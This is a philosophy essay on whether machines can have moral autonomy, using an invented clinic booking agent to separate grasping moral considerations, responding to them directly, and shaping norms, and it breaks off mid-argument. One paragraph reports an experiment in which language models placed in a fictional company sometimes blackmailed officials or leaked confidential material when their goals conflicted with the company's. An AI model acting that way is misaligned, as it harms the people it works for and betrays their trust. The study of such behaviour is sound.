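# Moral autonomy and machines: grasping moral considerations, responding to them, and helping to shape moral norms

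## What moral autonomy means and the three capacities it is said to require

Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern one's conduct by one's own moral judgment. Someone who hands in a lost wallet because she has concluded that she ought to is exercising it, while someone who does so only because her employer has a policy on wallets is exercising little or no moral autonomy. Philosophers developed the idea for human beings, most of them starting from the work of Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century. In recent decades they have also asked whether a machine could have it. The question is now a practical one because companies let AI agents (programs that pursue a task by themselves, including by sending messages and changing records) decide who gets what.

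In an invented case, a clinic has an AI agent that books its appointments. When a patient cancels, the agent rings everyone on the waiting list at once and gives the slot to whoever answers first. The practice manager chose this rule because it fills slots quickly. Deaf patients always lose out, which nobody intended and nobody notices for some months.

### Grasp, direct response and norm-making

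Does the agent see that this matters? The figures alone won't do it. A very simple program could report that deaf patients got none of the last forty cancelled slots, just as it could report that none went to people called Martin. The exclusion of deaf patients is a *moral consideration*, a fact that counts morally for or against doing something, and the shortage of Martins presumably isn't. To *grasp* a moral consideration is to see that a fact matters morally, and how and why it does: here, that a place in the queue should depend on need or on time waited, and that hearing a phone has nothing to do with either. An agent that had grasped this could start to worry about nurses on night shift, who are asleep when the phone rings, without anybody having brought them up. (Philosophers call this ability to connect moral conclusions with their reasons, and to carry the reasons to new cases, moral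 understanding.)

Suppose next that the agent starts texting deaf patients before it rings anyone else. This is an improvement, but the agent could have made it for several reasons. It might have been following a line about accessibility in the clinic's handbook. Its training might have disposed it to do whatever its supervisors tend to approve of. Or it might have been responding to the very fact that these patients were losing out. Only the last is *direct response*. The handbook and the approval are *proxies*, things that usually accompany the moral consideration and that the agent acts on instead. An onlooker can't tell whether the agent is responding to a proxy or to the consideration itself until the two favour different actions, as when the manager lets it be known that she would rather not hear about deaf patients.

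Suppose the agent now drafts a better rule: contact people by whatever means they prefer, wait half an hour, and give the slot to whoever has waited longest. Drafting a rule is easier than *norm-making*, which means taking part in how a community sets, applies, enforces, contests and revises its norms. Some of what this requires lies outside the agent. If the manager treats the draft like a spelling suggestion, which she can accept or ignore without owing anyone a reason, the agent has only supplied text for other people's norm-making. To take part, it would need *standing*, a recognised position from which it can make claims on others and they can hold it to account.

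People often have one of these capacities without the others. An accountant who teaches ethics to trainees can explain better than anyone else in her firm why raiding a pension fund wrongs the pensioners, yet she raids it. She grasps the moral consideration but doesn't respond to it, and she has had no part in writing her profession's rules. A toddler who sees another child crying gives up his own biscuit. He is responding to the child's distress, not hoping for praise, but he can't explain why distress matters and has no say in how the nursery is run. A member of parliament votes for a disabled access law without reading it because the party whip told him to. His vote still counts as much toward making the norm as that of a colleague who campaigned for the law for ten years.

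The toddler is the weakest of these cases. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, counts toddlers as agents, because they can act, but not as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Philosophers who think a moral consideration has to move someone *as* a moral consideration will deny that the toddler responds in the relevant sense, and will say that direct response requires at least a little grasp. They may be right, but grasp and response would still be separate capacities, since the accountant has plenty of grasp and no response. Someone can also have both and lack only standing. Nineteenth-century women who campaigned for the vote understood the injustice and acted on it, but the law gave them no say in making it.

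A gap like the accountant's appears in language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues placed models from several developers in a fictional company, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails unsupervised. The experimenters then created a conflict, for instance by having the company change direction. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to malicious behaviour, such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors, although these models score well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgment. So a good score on judging cases is poor evidence about conduct. The parallel with the accountant is loose, though, because a model could score well without grasping what makes its verdicts right.

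### Where the three-part analysis comes from

No single author seems to have set out these three capacities together as the conditions of moral autonomy, and each has its own literature. Work on moral knowledge and understanding deals with grasping moral considerations. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, for example, requires a moral agent to have an adequate understanding of concepts such as "obligatory" and "permissible" and to grasp at least the basic moral principles. The idea of responding directly to moral considerations comes from an old distinction between acting for a reason and merely acting in line with it. Sceptics about machines rely heavily on this distinction, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists it among their main grounds for denying that current AI systems are moral agents, along with the lack of consciousness, moral understanding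 and intentionality (the property thoughts have of being about something). The idea of helping to shape moral norms comes from political philosophy and theories of social practice. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes participation in normative practices among the capacities behind human moral judgment, along with inference, feeling, bodily experience and social learning.

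*Artificial Persons* (2026) comes closest to a combined account. It borrows the idea of a "first moral power" from the political philosopher John Rawls and describes it as a general competence with norms, the capacity to form judgments and restrain one's actions in light of a wide range of them. It argues that an AI system that reliably grasps, applies and acts from normative considerations would be exercising that capacity, and that sceptics need to explain why it should matter less in a system that feels nothing. This account covers grasping moral considerations and something close to responding to them directly. It largely overlaps with Semler's list of what moral agency requires (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding).

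Neither list includes making and revising norms, which could suggest that this isn't part of moral autonomy. A hermit with no community to make rules for can surely live by her own moral judgment. But someone who may only apply rules that others have fixed, however intelligently, does seem to govern herself less than someone who can get the rules changed. How much weight norm-making deserves depends on which of these points one finds more convincing. A machine might do well at living by its own moral judgment, as the hermit does, but have little ability to get rules changed.

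### Moral autonomy and its neighbours

Most of these ideas descend from Kant's *autonomy of the will*, which is narrower than the modern phrase suggests. For Kant, an autonomous will is a law to itself. It acts on principles that it could will everyone to act on, and it doesn't need a further desire to make them binding. In Kant's example, a person who tells the truth to protect his reputation takes his principle from something he wants. Kant calls this heteronomy, rule by something other than the will itself. A person with an autonomous will would refuse to lie even if the lie could bring him no discredit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that Kant treats all inclinations and emotional responses as external to the will's lawgiving, so someone moved to help by sympathy alone is also acting heteronomously. By this standard, the toddler with the biscuit is a candidate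 for direct response but not for autonomy of the will.

People cannot repeal or amend Kant's "self-given law" as lawmakers usually can their own laws, and this matters for norm-making. Kleingeld, in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy* (2018), points out that for Kant neither the validity nor the content of the highest moral principle is up to the agent. Kleingeld reads the talk of lawgiving as an analogy with politics. Kant was lecturing on political theory while he wrote his main work on autonomy, and he taught that a law is just if it could have come from the agreement of the whole people. A legislator applies this test in thought, and no actual agreement is needed. Likewise, a person is to regard herself as giving universal laws through the principles she acts on, and to judge her conduct accordingly.

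Scholars disagree about how far even this goes. In *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, Kleingeld defends a position developed with Marcus Willaschek, that Kant never says the supreme principle of morality is self-legislated. Both regard the opposite view as a widespread assumption. On their reading, Kant's idea of autonomy concerns more specific laws, such as the law that requires promoting the happiness of others. According to *Aspects of Practical Bindingness in Kant*, Kant's readers do agree that the moral law binds all human agents whatever their particular interests. Kant's self-given law is therefore no model for a negotiation in which the clinic's manager, its patients and its booking agent bargain over a new rule for cancelled slots. The idea that people make their norms by negotiating them has other roots, including Jean-Jacques Rousseau and later theories of shared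 norm-making. Rousseau tied moral liberty, or mastery over oneself, to civil liberty and the ability to take part in legislation.

*Personal autonomy* means running one's own life, and most of what it covers has no particular moral content, such as whom to marry or whether to smoke. A gangster may have a great deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions philosophers have proposed for it into two families. Competency conditions concern rational thought, self-control and freedom from things like systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's desires are really her own. In the best-known version, they are if, on reflection, she wants to have the desires she acts on. Critics object that manipulation or oppression can shape her reflection as easily as her desires. A second layer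 of reflection could check the first, but it would need checking too, and so on without end. The same problem arises in asking whether an AI system's values are its own when a company designed them.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, and a plausible account of it has to include most adults. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. Anyone who proposes a test for machines should say which kind it tests for. If direct response required never letting approval sway one's conduct, the clinic's agent would fail, but so would the clinic's manager and nearly all its patients.

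*Engineering autonomy* has the least to do with morality. *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans the house without constant human supervision but doesn't set its own ends. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) replaces "autonomy" with "independence" when restating a well-known definition, because the two senses of "autonomy" are so easily confused. It notes that in phrases like "autonomous weapon", the word means only that no human is in direct control. The clinic's agent has this kind of autonomy from its first day at work, and would still have it if deaf patients never saw a doctor again.

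*Moral agency* is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does. Semler lists several meanings that authors have given the term, including having obligations, deserving praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters and being answerable to others, and warns that some of these can be present without others. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, stresses that a moral agent need not be good. It must be able to deliberate, reflect on its actions and weigh its reasons, so that others can fairly expect things of it. Erskine concluded that machines at that time lacked the "reflexive autonomy" this requires. Podschwadek argues that a machine capable of earning moral praise would also have to be capable of deciding against moral reasons.

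A person can be a moral agent without exercising moral autonomy, although some definitions make the two hard to separate by including self-government in moral agency. A soldier who shoots a prisoner because an officer told him to is a moral agent, and a court may convict him. But he deferred to the officer instead of governing his conduct by his own moral judgment.

### How developers train a language model

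Most of the machines now in dispute are language models or agents that run on one. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a large amount of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), and a procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the system can continue almost any text, including arguments about fairness. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, first by giving it good answers to imitate. People, or another model working from written principles, also compare alternative answers, and developers turn those comparisons into a score called a reward and adjust the network towards answers that score higher. They also reward it for completing tasks whose results a program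 can check, such as writing code that passes its tests. Much of the reward therefore tracks what judges approve of, and approval can serve as a proxy. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools like a calendar and a phone line and run it in a loop. In use, the system typically draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, a process called sampling, and the adjustable numbers usually stay as training left them.

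### Inner states or functions

Whether a system with that history could have any of the three capacities depends partly on what it takes to have one. Behdadi and Munthe sort accounts of artificial moral agency into two camps. On the *standard view*, a moral agent must have rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. On the *functionalist view*, the right pattern of behaviour and reaction is enough.

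Deborah Johnson is the main proponent of the standard view in this debate. She holds that an agent must have desires, beliefs and similar attitudes that together give it a reason to act, and that this inner state must directly cause what its body does. Machines have no such states, she argues, so their behaviour has causes but no reasons. She also raises a separate objection, that people designed them. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who are functionalists, require that an agent interact with its surroundings, be able to change itself and its interactions without an immediate outside influence, and be able to alter how it does so in light of the results. They call this a "mind-less morality". The clinic's agent could meet all three requirements if it learned a little from its call records. It would then be a source of the wrong done to deaf patients, although Floridi and Sanders would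 not blame it. Johnson would attribute the wrong to the manager and the developers.

Floridi and Sanders's conditions contain nothing about morality. An agent could satisfy all of them without grasping any moral consideration, so passing their test is very little evidence of moral autonomy. Michael and Susan Anderson come closer when they ask that a machine do what is morally correct and justify it by citing an acceptable ethical principle. But the agent that texts deaf patients because of a line in the handbook, and quotes that line as its justification, would still pass.

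Semler's position is more demanding than either of these but still doesn't require consciousness. He keeps the stringent capacities of the standard view and argues that each can exist in an entity that feels nothing. This is easiest to see with beliefs. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, yet the belief still guides someone who packs a passport for Zurich. Behdadi and Munthe make a related point against Johnson, that the capacities on her list look like dispositions, which a machine might have without any experience. If that is right, the two camps disagree less than they seem to, and the remaining question is whether moral capacities in particular require feeling.

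Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models fall short on other grounds. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that owns its commitments and whose thoughts are about things in their own right, not because people interpret them that way. A language model, by contrast, maps inputs to outputs probabilistically, using mappings it learned from data, and the randomness of sampling doesn't turn an output into a choice. The point about randomness seems correct. The point about mappings is not enough to support the conclusion, because a complete physical description of a human brain might leave out choices and commitments too. Misselhorn similarly observes that determinism is no reason to deny that human beings are agents. Keshet's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a model's apparent thoughts get their meaning only from people.

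Another approach, which Behdadi and Munthe credit to Johansson, is to treat a machine that shows all the outward signs of the relevant inner states *as if* it had them, as people do with one another. In practice, however, people are stricter with machines. If a host serves a vegan lunch and explains that it seemed the right thing to do, guests generally believe it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) uses this example to show how much less readily people would believe the same explanation from an artificial agent. For agents that learn from reward, the paper proposes examining the situations the agent can represent, the actions open to it, the reward signal, the learning procedure and the resulting policy. The clinic's manager has some reason to do the same. Her agent learned to produce explanations from human writing, so she should expect a moving paragraph about fairness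 to deaf patients whether or not fairness had anything to do with the texting.

Both camps assume that the answer depends on what the machine is like. *Asymmetric Communication* denies this for at least part of the question, arguing that a place in a normative practice is a standing people confer, not a capacity a system has or lacks. Behdadi and Munthe want to drop the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and ask instead how far people should include machines in practices such as holding one another responsible. Misselhorn grants some machines moral agency in a functional sense, but thinks that this status too depends on human purposes and interpretations. In her example, a chatbot built to help people in a mental crisis keeps running after humanity has died out. She says it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to regard it as one, although the last human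 survivor would still have been one. This looks wrong for grasp and direct response, since whether the accountant understands what she is doing to the pensioners doesn't depend on who is watching. It is much more plausible for norm-making. Whether a rule proposed by the clinic's booking agent counts depends on what the manager and the patients are prepared to do with it, so the clinic couldn't find out even by inspecting every number inside the agent.

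## What it is to grasp a moral consideration

The clinic's booking agent can look up the last forty cancelled slots and the record of every patient it rang about them, so it has all the facts it needs to discover that deaf patients always lose out. To grasp that this matters morally, it would also need moral concepts, the ability to notice the facts they apply to, a tendency to count those facts as reasons, and some understanding of why they are reasons. An agent could have some of these and lack others, and its mistakes would depend on which it lacked.

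### From concepts to understanding

For Semler, having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than attaching a word to stock examples. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. In the same way, an agent with the concept of unfairness should be able to apply it to a queue, a salary or a will, and to see that the queue would be fair if the sickest patients went first. It needn't know everything about unfairness, since nobody possesses any concept completely. (Whether a being that has never felt pain can know enough about pain is a separate dispute.)

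If the agent had only the concepts, it would answer correctly when the manager asked whether excluding deaf patients is unfair, but it would go on excluding them because nobody had asked about its own waiting list. People have this trouble too. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) retells Karen Jones's story of Peter, who knows what sexism is and is committed to opposing it. He can spot blatant cases, and can sometimes see a subtler one once women explain it to him, but he is bad at picking out the next subtle case for himself.

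Suppose the agent does notice, and every Friday it reports under "fairness" that deaf patients got no cancelled slots that week. When a patient cancels on Monday, it still phones everyone at once. Semler illustrates this gap between noticing a moral consideration and treating it as a reason with Aleks, who can get home quickly by a path on which he will injure a bystander, or slowly by one on which nobody gets hurt. Aleks could register the injury as morally significant and still not count it against the quick path. Someone may also fail in the opposite way, by treating pain as an excellent reason to stop what he is doing but being so bad at reading faces that he rarely knows when anyone is in pain.

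Counting a fact as a reason means giving it weight in deciding what to do. A person can do this and still act wrongly. The accountant who raids the pension fund may count the pensioners' loss as a reason not to, but want the money more.

An agent might even give the exclusion of deaf patients its proper weight without understanding why it matters. It would then do well until the case changed a little. It might see nothing wrong with announcing open appointments only in English. It might also object if deaf patients got fewer appointments at the hay fever clinic, even if the only reason was that fewer of them had hay fever.

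### Hills's six abilities

Hills gives an exact account of what this agent is missing. To understand why something is wrong, a person must judge that it is wrong, judge correctly what makes it wrong, and have six abilities that she can exercise in suitable circumstances. In the clinic, let *p* be the claim that it is wrong to give cancelled slots to whoever answers the phone first. Let *q* be the reason, which is that this rule shuts patients out for being unable to hear a phone, and that has nothing to do with how ill they are or how long they have waited. Some of the abilities also involve a similar but not identical claim and reason. Let *p′* be the claim that it is wrong to offer slots only through a smartphone app, and let *q′* be the reason, which is that patients who can't afford a smartphone never see the offer.

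1. *Following someone else's explanation of why p.* When the manager explains what is unfair about the ring-round, the agent can follow her well enough to see that her explanation would fail if deaf patients had a relay service that answered as fast as anyone else.
2. *Explaining why p in one's own words.* The agent can put the point to a doctor who cares only about empty slots, without reciting the handbook.
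3. *Concluding p from q.* Told only that the rule shuts out patients who can't hear a phone, the agent concludes that the rule is wrong, or probably wrong.
4. *Concluding p′ from q′.* Told that some patients can't afford a smartphone and never see the offers, it concludes that using only the app is wrong, though nobody has mentioned deafness.
5. *Supplying q, given p.* Told only that the ring-round is wrong, it works out that the trouble lies in who can't answer, and not in, say, the cost of the calls.
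6. *Supplying q′, given p′.* Told that using only the app is wrong, it thinks of the patients without smartphones.

Understanding differs from knowledge mainly in the abilities that involve *p′* and *q′*. A clerk who reads in an inspector's letter that the ring-round is wrong because it shuts out deaf patients knows why it is wrong, but he may still have nothing to say about the app. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to do something, which people mostly learn by practice and can't easily learn by being told. Moral understanding also requires getting the morality right, so a fluent defence of a mistaken principle doesn't count, however well the speaker extends it to new cases.

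Understanding also comes in degrees. Waggoner, in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, holds that it deepens as a person grasps more of the moral reasons, including those on the other side. An agent that saw only the harm to deaf patients would understand the case less well than one that also saw what the manager was trying to achieve. The ring-round fills slots fast, and an empty slot means that somebody stays ill for longer. The article's subtitle, "Grasping Less but Acting Better", suggests that grasping more is not always an advantage in practice.

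The list is incomplete as an account of grasp as a whole. The abilities concern what someone can do with a moral claim or a reason once she is aware of it, and none of them is the ability to find *q* in the call records. An agent could have all six and still fail to notice for months that deaf patients were losing out, much as Peter fails to notice sexism.

Other philosophers object that the list puts too much weight on being able to explain. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills confuses having it with being able to put it into words. A person can know that something is wrong without being able to explain why. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, also rejects the ability account, and treats grasp as a kind of knowledge that rests on a person's moral appreciation and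 is closely tied to the virtues.

### McDowell's virtuous person

Noticing is central to the account that McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, draws from Aristotle. In McDowell's example, a kind person reliably does the kind thing because the situation calls for it, and not from blind instinct, as a lioness defends her cubs. She must therefore be aware, each time, that the situation calls for it. McDowell describes this awareness as a reliable sensitivity, a sort of perceptual capacity. She may be unable to explain it, and may not even have the concept of kindness, so long as she thinks of what she does as "the thing to do".

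Imagine that before the clinic bought its agent, a receptionist called Doreen handled cancellations. She rang people in order, and when she reached Mr Hale, who is deaf, she walked to his daughter's shop and left a message. If anyone had asked her why, she would have said you couldn't just leave him out.

Doreen has to be sensitive to more than other people's feelings. Suppose a caller in tears begs for a slot when another patient has a better claim to it. Someone who was merely gentle with other people's feelings would wrongly give in. McDowell infers that nobody can be fully kind without also being sensitive to rights and fairness. On this view, the virtues people call separate are aspects of a single ability to recognise what situations require.

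The ability to grasp a moral consideration consists largely in seeing the right fact as salient. In McDowell's example, someone misses a pleasant party because a friend is in trouble and open to being comforted. Many facts about that evening could have moved her, and the one that stood out reflects her idea of how to live. McDowell adds that for a virtuous person the opposing considerations are silenced rather than outweighed. A brave person who sees that she must stay does not see the danger, in that situation, as any reason to leave.

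McDowell argues that this sensitivity is *uncodifiable*, meaning that nobody could write it down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, a case will eventually arise in which applying them mechanically seems wrong even to their author. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that consistent judgment must rest on a rule. A pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, sure that he is carrying on as before. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. According to McDowell, people go on in the same way, in arithmetic as in morals, because they share a sense of what is similar to what, which comes from a common human nature and way of life. This shared sense lets a child learn from a few examples and a little talk, then go on to new cases without further help. It also explains why moral arguments sometimes end in "But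 don't you see?", although a well-chosen description can still change the other person's mind.

Doreen may meet all of McDowell's requirements, but if all she can ever say is that you couldn't leave Mr Hale out, she lacks the explanatory abilities Hills requires.

They also differ over the accountant. She could have all six of Hills's abilities with regard to the pensioners and still raid their fund. On McDowell's account, nobody sees a situation exactly as a virtuous person sees it and then acts badly, so the accountant's desire for money must be clouding her view. This claim concerns the special clarity of the fully virtuous, for whom the money would not have counted as a reason to raid the fund at all. McDowell accepts that people can flout a reason even when nothing clouds their appreciation of it. So an ordinary grasp of a reason, which is all that most people ever have, does not guarantee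 that they will act on it.

In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) returns to the idea that understanding is a kind of seeing. Hills finds the idea promising because it would help explain why moral understanding is worth having, but concludes that it faces a dilemma with no easy solution.

Doreen's case suggests a way to combine parts of both accounts. One good decision about Mr Hale is weak evidence that she grasps anything, since she might just be fond of him. If she also makes arrangements for a patient who speaks little English, but not for one who merely dislikes the phone, she is applying the same reason across cases. That is much of what Hills wants, and Doreen has done it without putting the reason into words. Her silence would matter more if the manager proposed to abolish her arrangements and she had to defend them, but defending a practice is more a part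 of shaping norms than of grasping a moral consideration.

### Young children and the moral/conventional distinction

Psychologists have a standard test of whether people see that some wrongs don't depend on rules. Lawrence Kohlberg held that children up to about six more or less equate wrong behaviour with behaviour that gets punished. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts how, from the 1970s, Turiel and his colleagues told children short stories about familiar misdeeds, such as hitting another child or talking in class without raising a hand. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, whether it would be wrong somewhere else, and why.

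Most children can tell the two kinds of misdeed apart by their fourth birthday, and *Psychopaths and blame* puts the age as low as three. They judge that hitting is wrong whatever the principal says, because it hurts, but that talking out of turn is wrong only where there is a rule against it. A child who answers like this has grasped that hitting is wrong because of the hurt and not because of the teacher. She can also give the reason when told the verdict, which is one of Hills's abilities, though nobody would expect her to see what is wrong with the clinic's ring-round. If toddlers lack moral concepts, as Semler holds, these results suggest that children acquire the first few soon afterwards. The change is gradual. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, observe that infants who hit, bite and kick their caregivers typically grow into children who condemn most violence.

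It is unclear whether the test picks out moral judgment. Most studies used playground offences. When Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) and Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2015) asked about wrongs committed by adults, such as slavery and wife-beating, the pattern largely disappeared, though critics dispute their methods. Answers also depend on what people believe about the facts. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, treated a widow's eating fish as a serious moral wrong, while Americans saw nothing wrong in it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus believed fish would arouse the widow, and might lead her to have sex and offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, both groups may have grasped the same moral consideration, that one shouldn't cause suffering, and disagreed only about whether a widow's eating fish would cause it.

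### What the studies of psychopaths found

Psychopaths seem a useful test case because they typically reason well and know the rules, yet often harm people without remorse. In 1995 the psychologist R. James Blair gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopathic prisoners of normal intelligence and ten other prisoners, all on charges of murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths responded to moral and conventional offences in the same way. In 1997 Blair found something similar in children with psychopathic tendencies.

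Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't have normal moral concepts. Neil Levy argued that psychopaths see hurting someone as no more wrong than double-parking, which gives grounds for excusing them from moral responsibility altogether. This doesn't fit Blair's result. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths he studied put too many offences in the *moral* category, tending to say that no offence would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. If their answers were sincere, they saw talking in class as a moral offence like hitting, rather than seeing hitting as a mere breach of convention. But the answers may have been insincere, since a prisoner who hopes to look reformed has good reason to condemn every offence.

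Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 imprisoned offenders, using a forced-choice format to discourage strategic answers. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he told the two kinds of offence apart, but some components of psychopathy helped explain performance, as did variables unrelated to it. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

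Their study is much better than Blair's, and it greatly weakens the case that his results from twenty prisoners seemed to support. It is also unclear what Blair's version of the test measured, because it relied partly on how serious people thought each offence was. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that when the conventional offences seemed as serious as the moral ones, ordinary children also failed to distinguish them.

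Studies that use other methods have produced conflicting results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment in which 102 students read ten moral dilemmas and answered whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers about what they would do (sacrificing one person to save several, for example), but not about what was acceptable. That resembles the accountant's combination of adequate grasp and poor response, although students' hypothetical choices are very different from crimes.

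*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that separate people's sensitivity to consequences from their sensitivity to moral norms. The most robust finding was that people high in psychopathy were less sensitive to norms in both their judgments and their decisions. This reduced sensitivity may also depend on the kind of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy was more strongly related to people's judgments about frightening others than to their judgments about injuring them.

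Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology report that juvenile offenders show a wide range of abnormalities in moral reasoning that adults with psychopathic traits don't. The adults' reasoning may have matured, or they may have learned to give acceptable answers.

In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used Turiel's test and five other tools. They concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment seem subtle, much subtler than their behaviour would suggest. That still looks about right, so psychopaths are poor evidence that some clever people have no grasp of moral considerations. Victor Kumar suggests that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments", which fits the results better than Levy's view does. But none of these studies covered anything like Hills's full list, so how well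 psychopaths understand *why* cruelty is wrong remains largely untested.

### The person with a good rulebook

Semler mentions someone who, by following a moral rulebook, recognises moral reasons, gives them the right weight and acts accordingly, but doesn't understand any of it. Suppose Doreen's replacement, Colin, works like this. A wise predecessor left him an excellent handbook, and he follows it strictly. If a patient is deaf, the rule is to leave a message with a relative, so he does. For a year he makes exactly the decisions Doreen would have made.

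Then Mr Hale falls out with his daughter. Doreen would see at once that the shop is no longer the place to leave a message. Colin leaves it there because that is the rule, and he notices nothing odd. If someone later tells him this was a mistake, he can add a line about family quarrels, but he will be no better prepared for the next surprise.

A cleverer handbook might avoid such failures by giving more general instructions, such as "make sure every patient has a fair chance to reply". But to follow that, Colin has to see what a fair chance would be for Mr Hale this week, and if he can do so reliably he grasps a good deal after all. So the example works best with specific rules, and with specific rules a year of perfect conduct tells us mainly that it was a quiet year. (Colin might have good grounds for trusting the handbook's author. Whether trust of that kind is compatible with autonomy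 is a question about moral deference.)

### How much grasp autonomy needs

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor set a very high standard. They say that a moral agent understands "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life". Semler, who quotes this, objects that most people would probably fail to meet it. People often act on intuition, find their own moral judgments conflicting and confusing, and couldn't give a coherent account of them, which even philosophers struggle to do. Semler keeps the definition's idea of connection, that an agent should see how moral reasons bear on one another and on what to do.

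The objection is only partly fair. Doreen has no coherent theory of ethics, but she may have plenty of embodied understanding of moral life, which is not a theory. Wallach and Vallor could say that ordinary decent people meet their standard every day without being able to describe it. But the words "holistic" and "integrated" make this reply hard to defend. Peter's understanding isn't integrated, since his commitment to equality doesn't extend to most of the sexism around him, and neither is the understanding of a devoted nurse who has never wondered whether animals matter. If gaps like these are enough to fail the standard, nearly everyone fails it.

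Hills avoids the problem by treating full moral understanding as an ideal. Most people fall short of it, and what they should do about that varies from person to person. The same is true of drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine. Some intemperate people should try to do the same, but others should not, because they won't stop at one. Likewise, some people should practise working out moral questions for themselves, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. This view doesn't imply that people who fall short of the ideal lose their standing as moral agents.

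A plausible account of basic autonomy must allow that most adults have it, so the grasp of moral considerations it requires should be modest. A person needs to notice many of the moral considerations that come up in her own life, count them as reasons, have a rough idea why they matter, and apply that idea to slightly different cases. It makes more sense to say that Peter grasps what is wrong with cruelty but has a poor grasp of what is wrong with sexism than to judge his moral grasp as a whole. He governs himself by his own moral judgment in most of his life, but he has less of that judgment to rely on where sexism is at issue.

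The same modest standard should apply to the clinic's agent. The clinic's manager could begin to check whether the agent meets it by giving it new cases, and by seeing whether it raises the exclusion of deaf patients before anyone asks. On Wallach and Vallor's standard these checks would be pointless, because a system without a body would fail whatever it did. Anyone who prefers that standard should explain what having a body adds to recognising that Mr Hale never gets a slot.

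## Arguments that a machine cannot grasp moral considerations

Some philosophers would deny that the clinic's agent grasped any moral considerations, even if it passed every check the manager could think of. It might raise the exclusion of deaf patients before anyone asked, explain what was wrong with ringing everyone at once, and spot the same fault in a booking system that worked only through a smartphone app. These philosophers have argued that grasp requires feeling, that nobody could turn morality into something a computer can follow, and that a machine is too removed from human life to see what people see in a situation. If any of these arguments works against every machine, passing the manager's checks could not show that the agent grasped moral considerations.

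### The argument from feeling

Philosophers of mind sometimes imagine a *zombie*, a creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent and answers that it couldn't. She regards algorithms as partial zombies, since they do some of the things people do, such as choosing between job candidates, and there is nothing it is like to be them. Her target is moral agency as a whole, but the part of her argument that bears on grasp runs roughly like this:

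1. To grasp why it matters that an act would hurt someone, an agent must understand what it is to be hurt.
2. Only an agent that has felt some pain or pleasure can understand that.
3. Machines feel nothing.
4. Therefore no machine can grasp why it matters that an act would hurt someone.

If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will step off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain. For a machine that feels nothing, she writes, values can at most be "items on a list", perhaps with a number beside each for its weight. She doesn't require anyone to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has some idea of what pain is like. When he considers doing something that might hurt somebody, he imagines the result and flinches, and that guides him.

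As Semler reports it, Rodogno similarly argues that a person can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only if she has learned to tell when certain emotions are called for. He gives the analogy of a blind woman whose device gives her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she couldn't grasp why some colours calm people, because the effect depends on what the colours look like. Someone without moral emotions would supposedly have the same trouble with wrongness.

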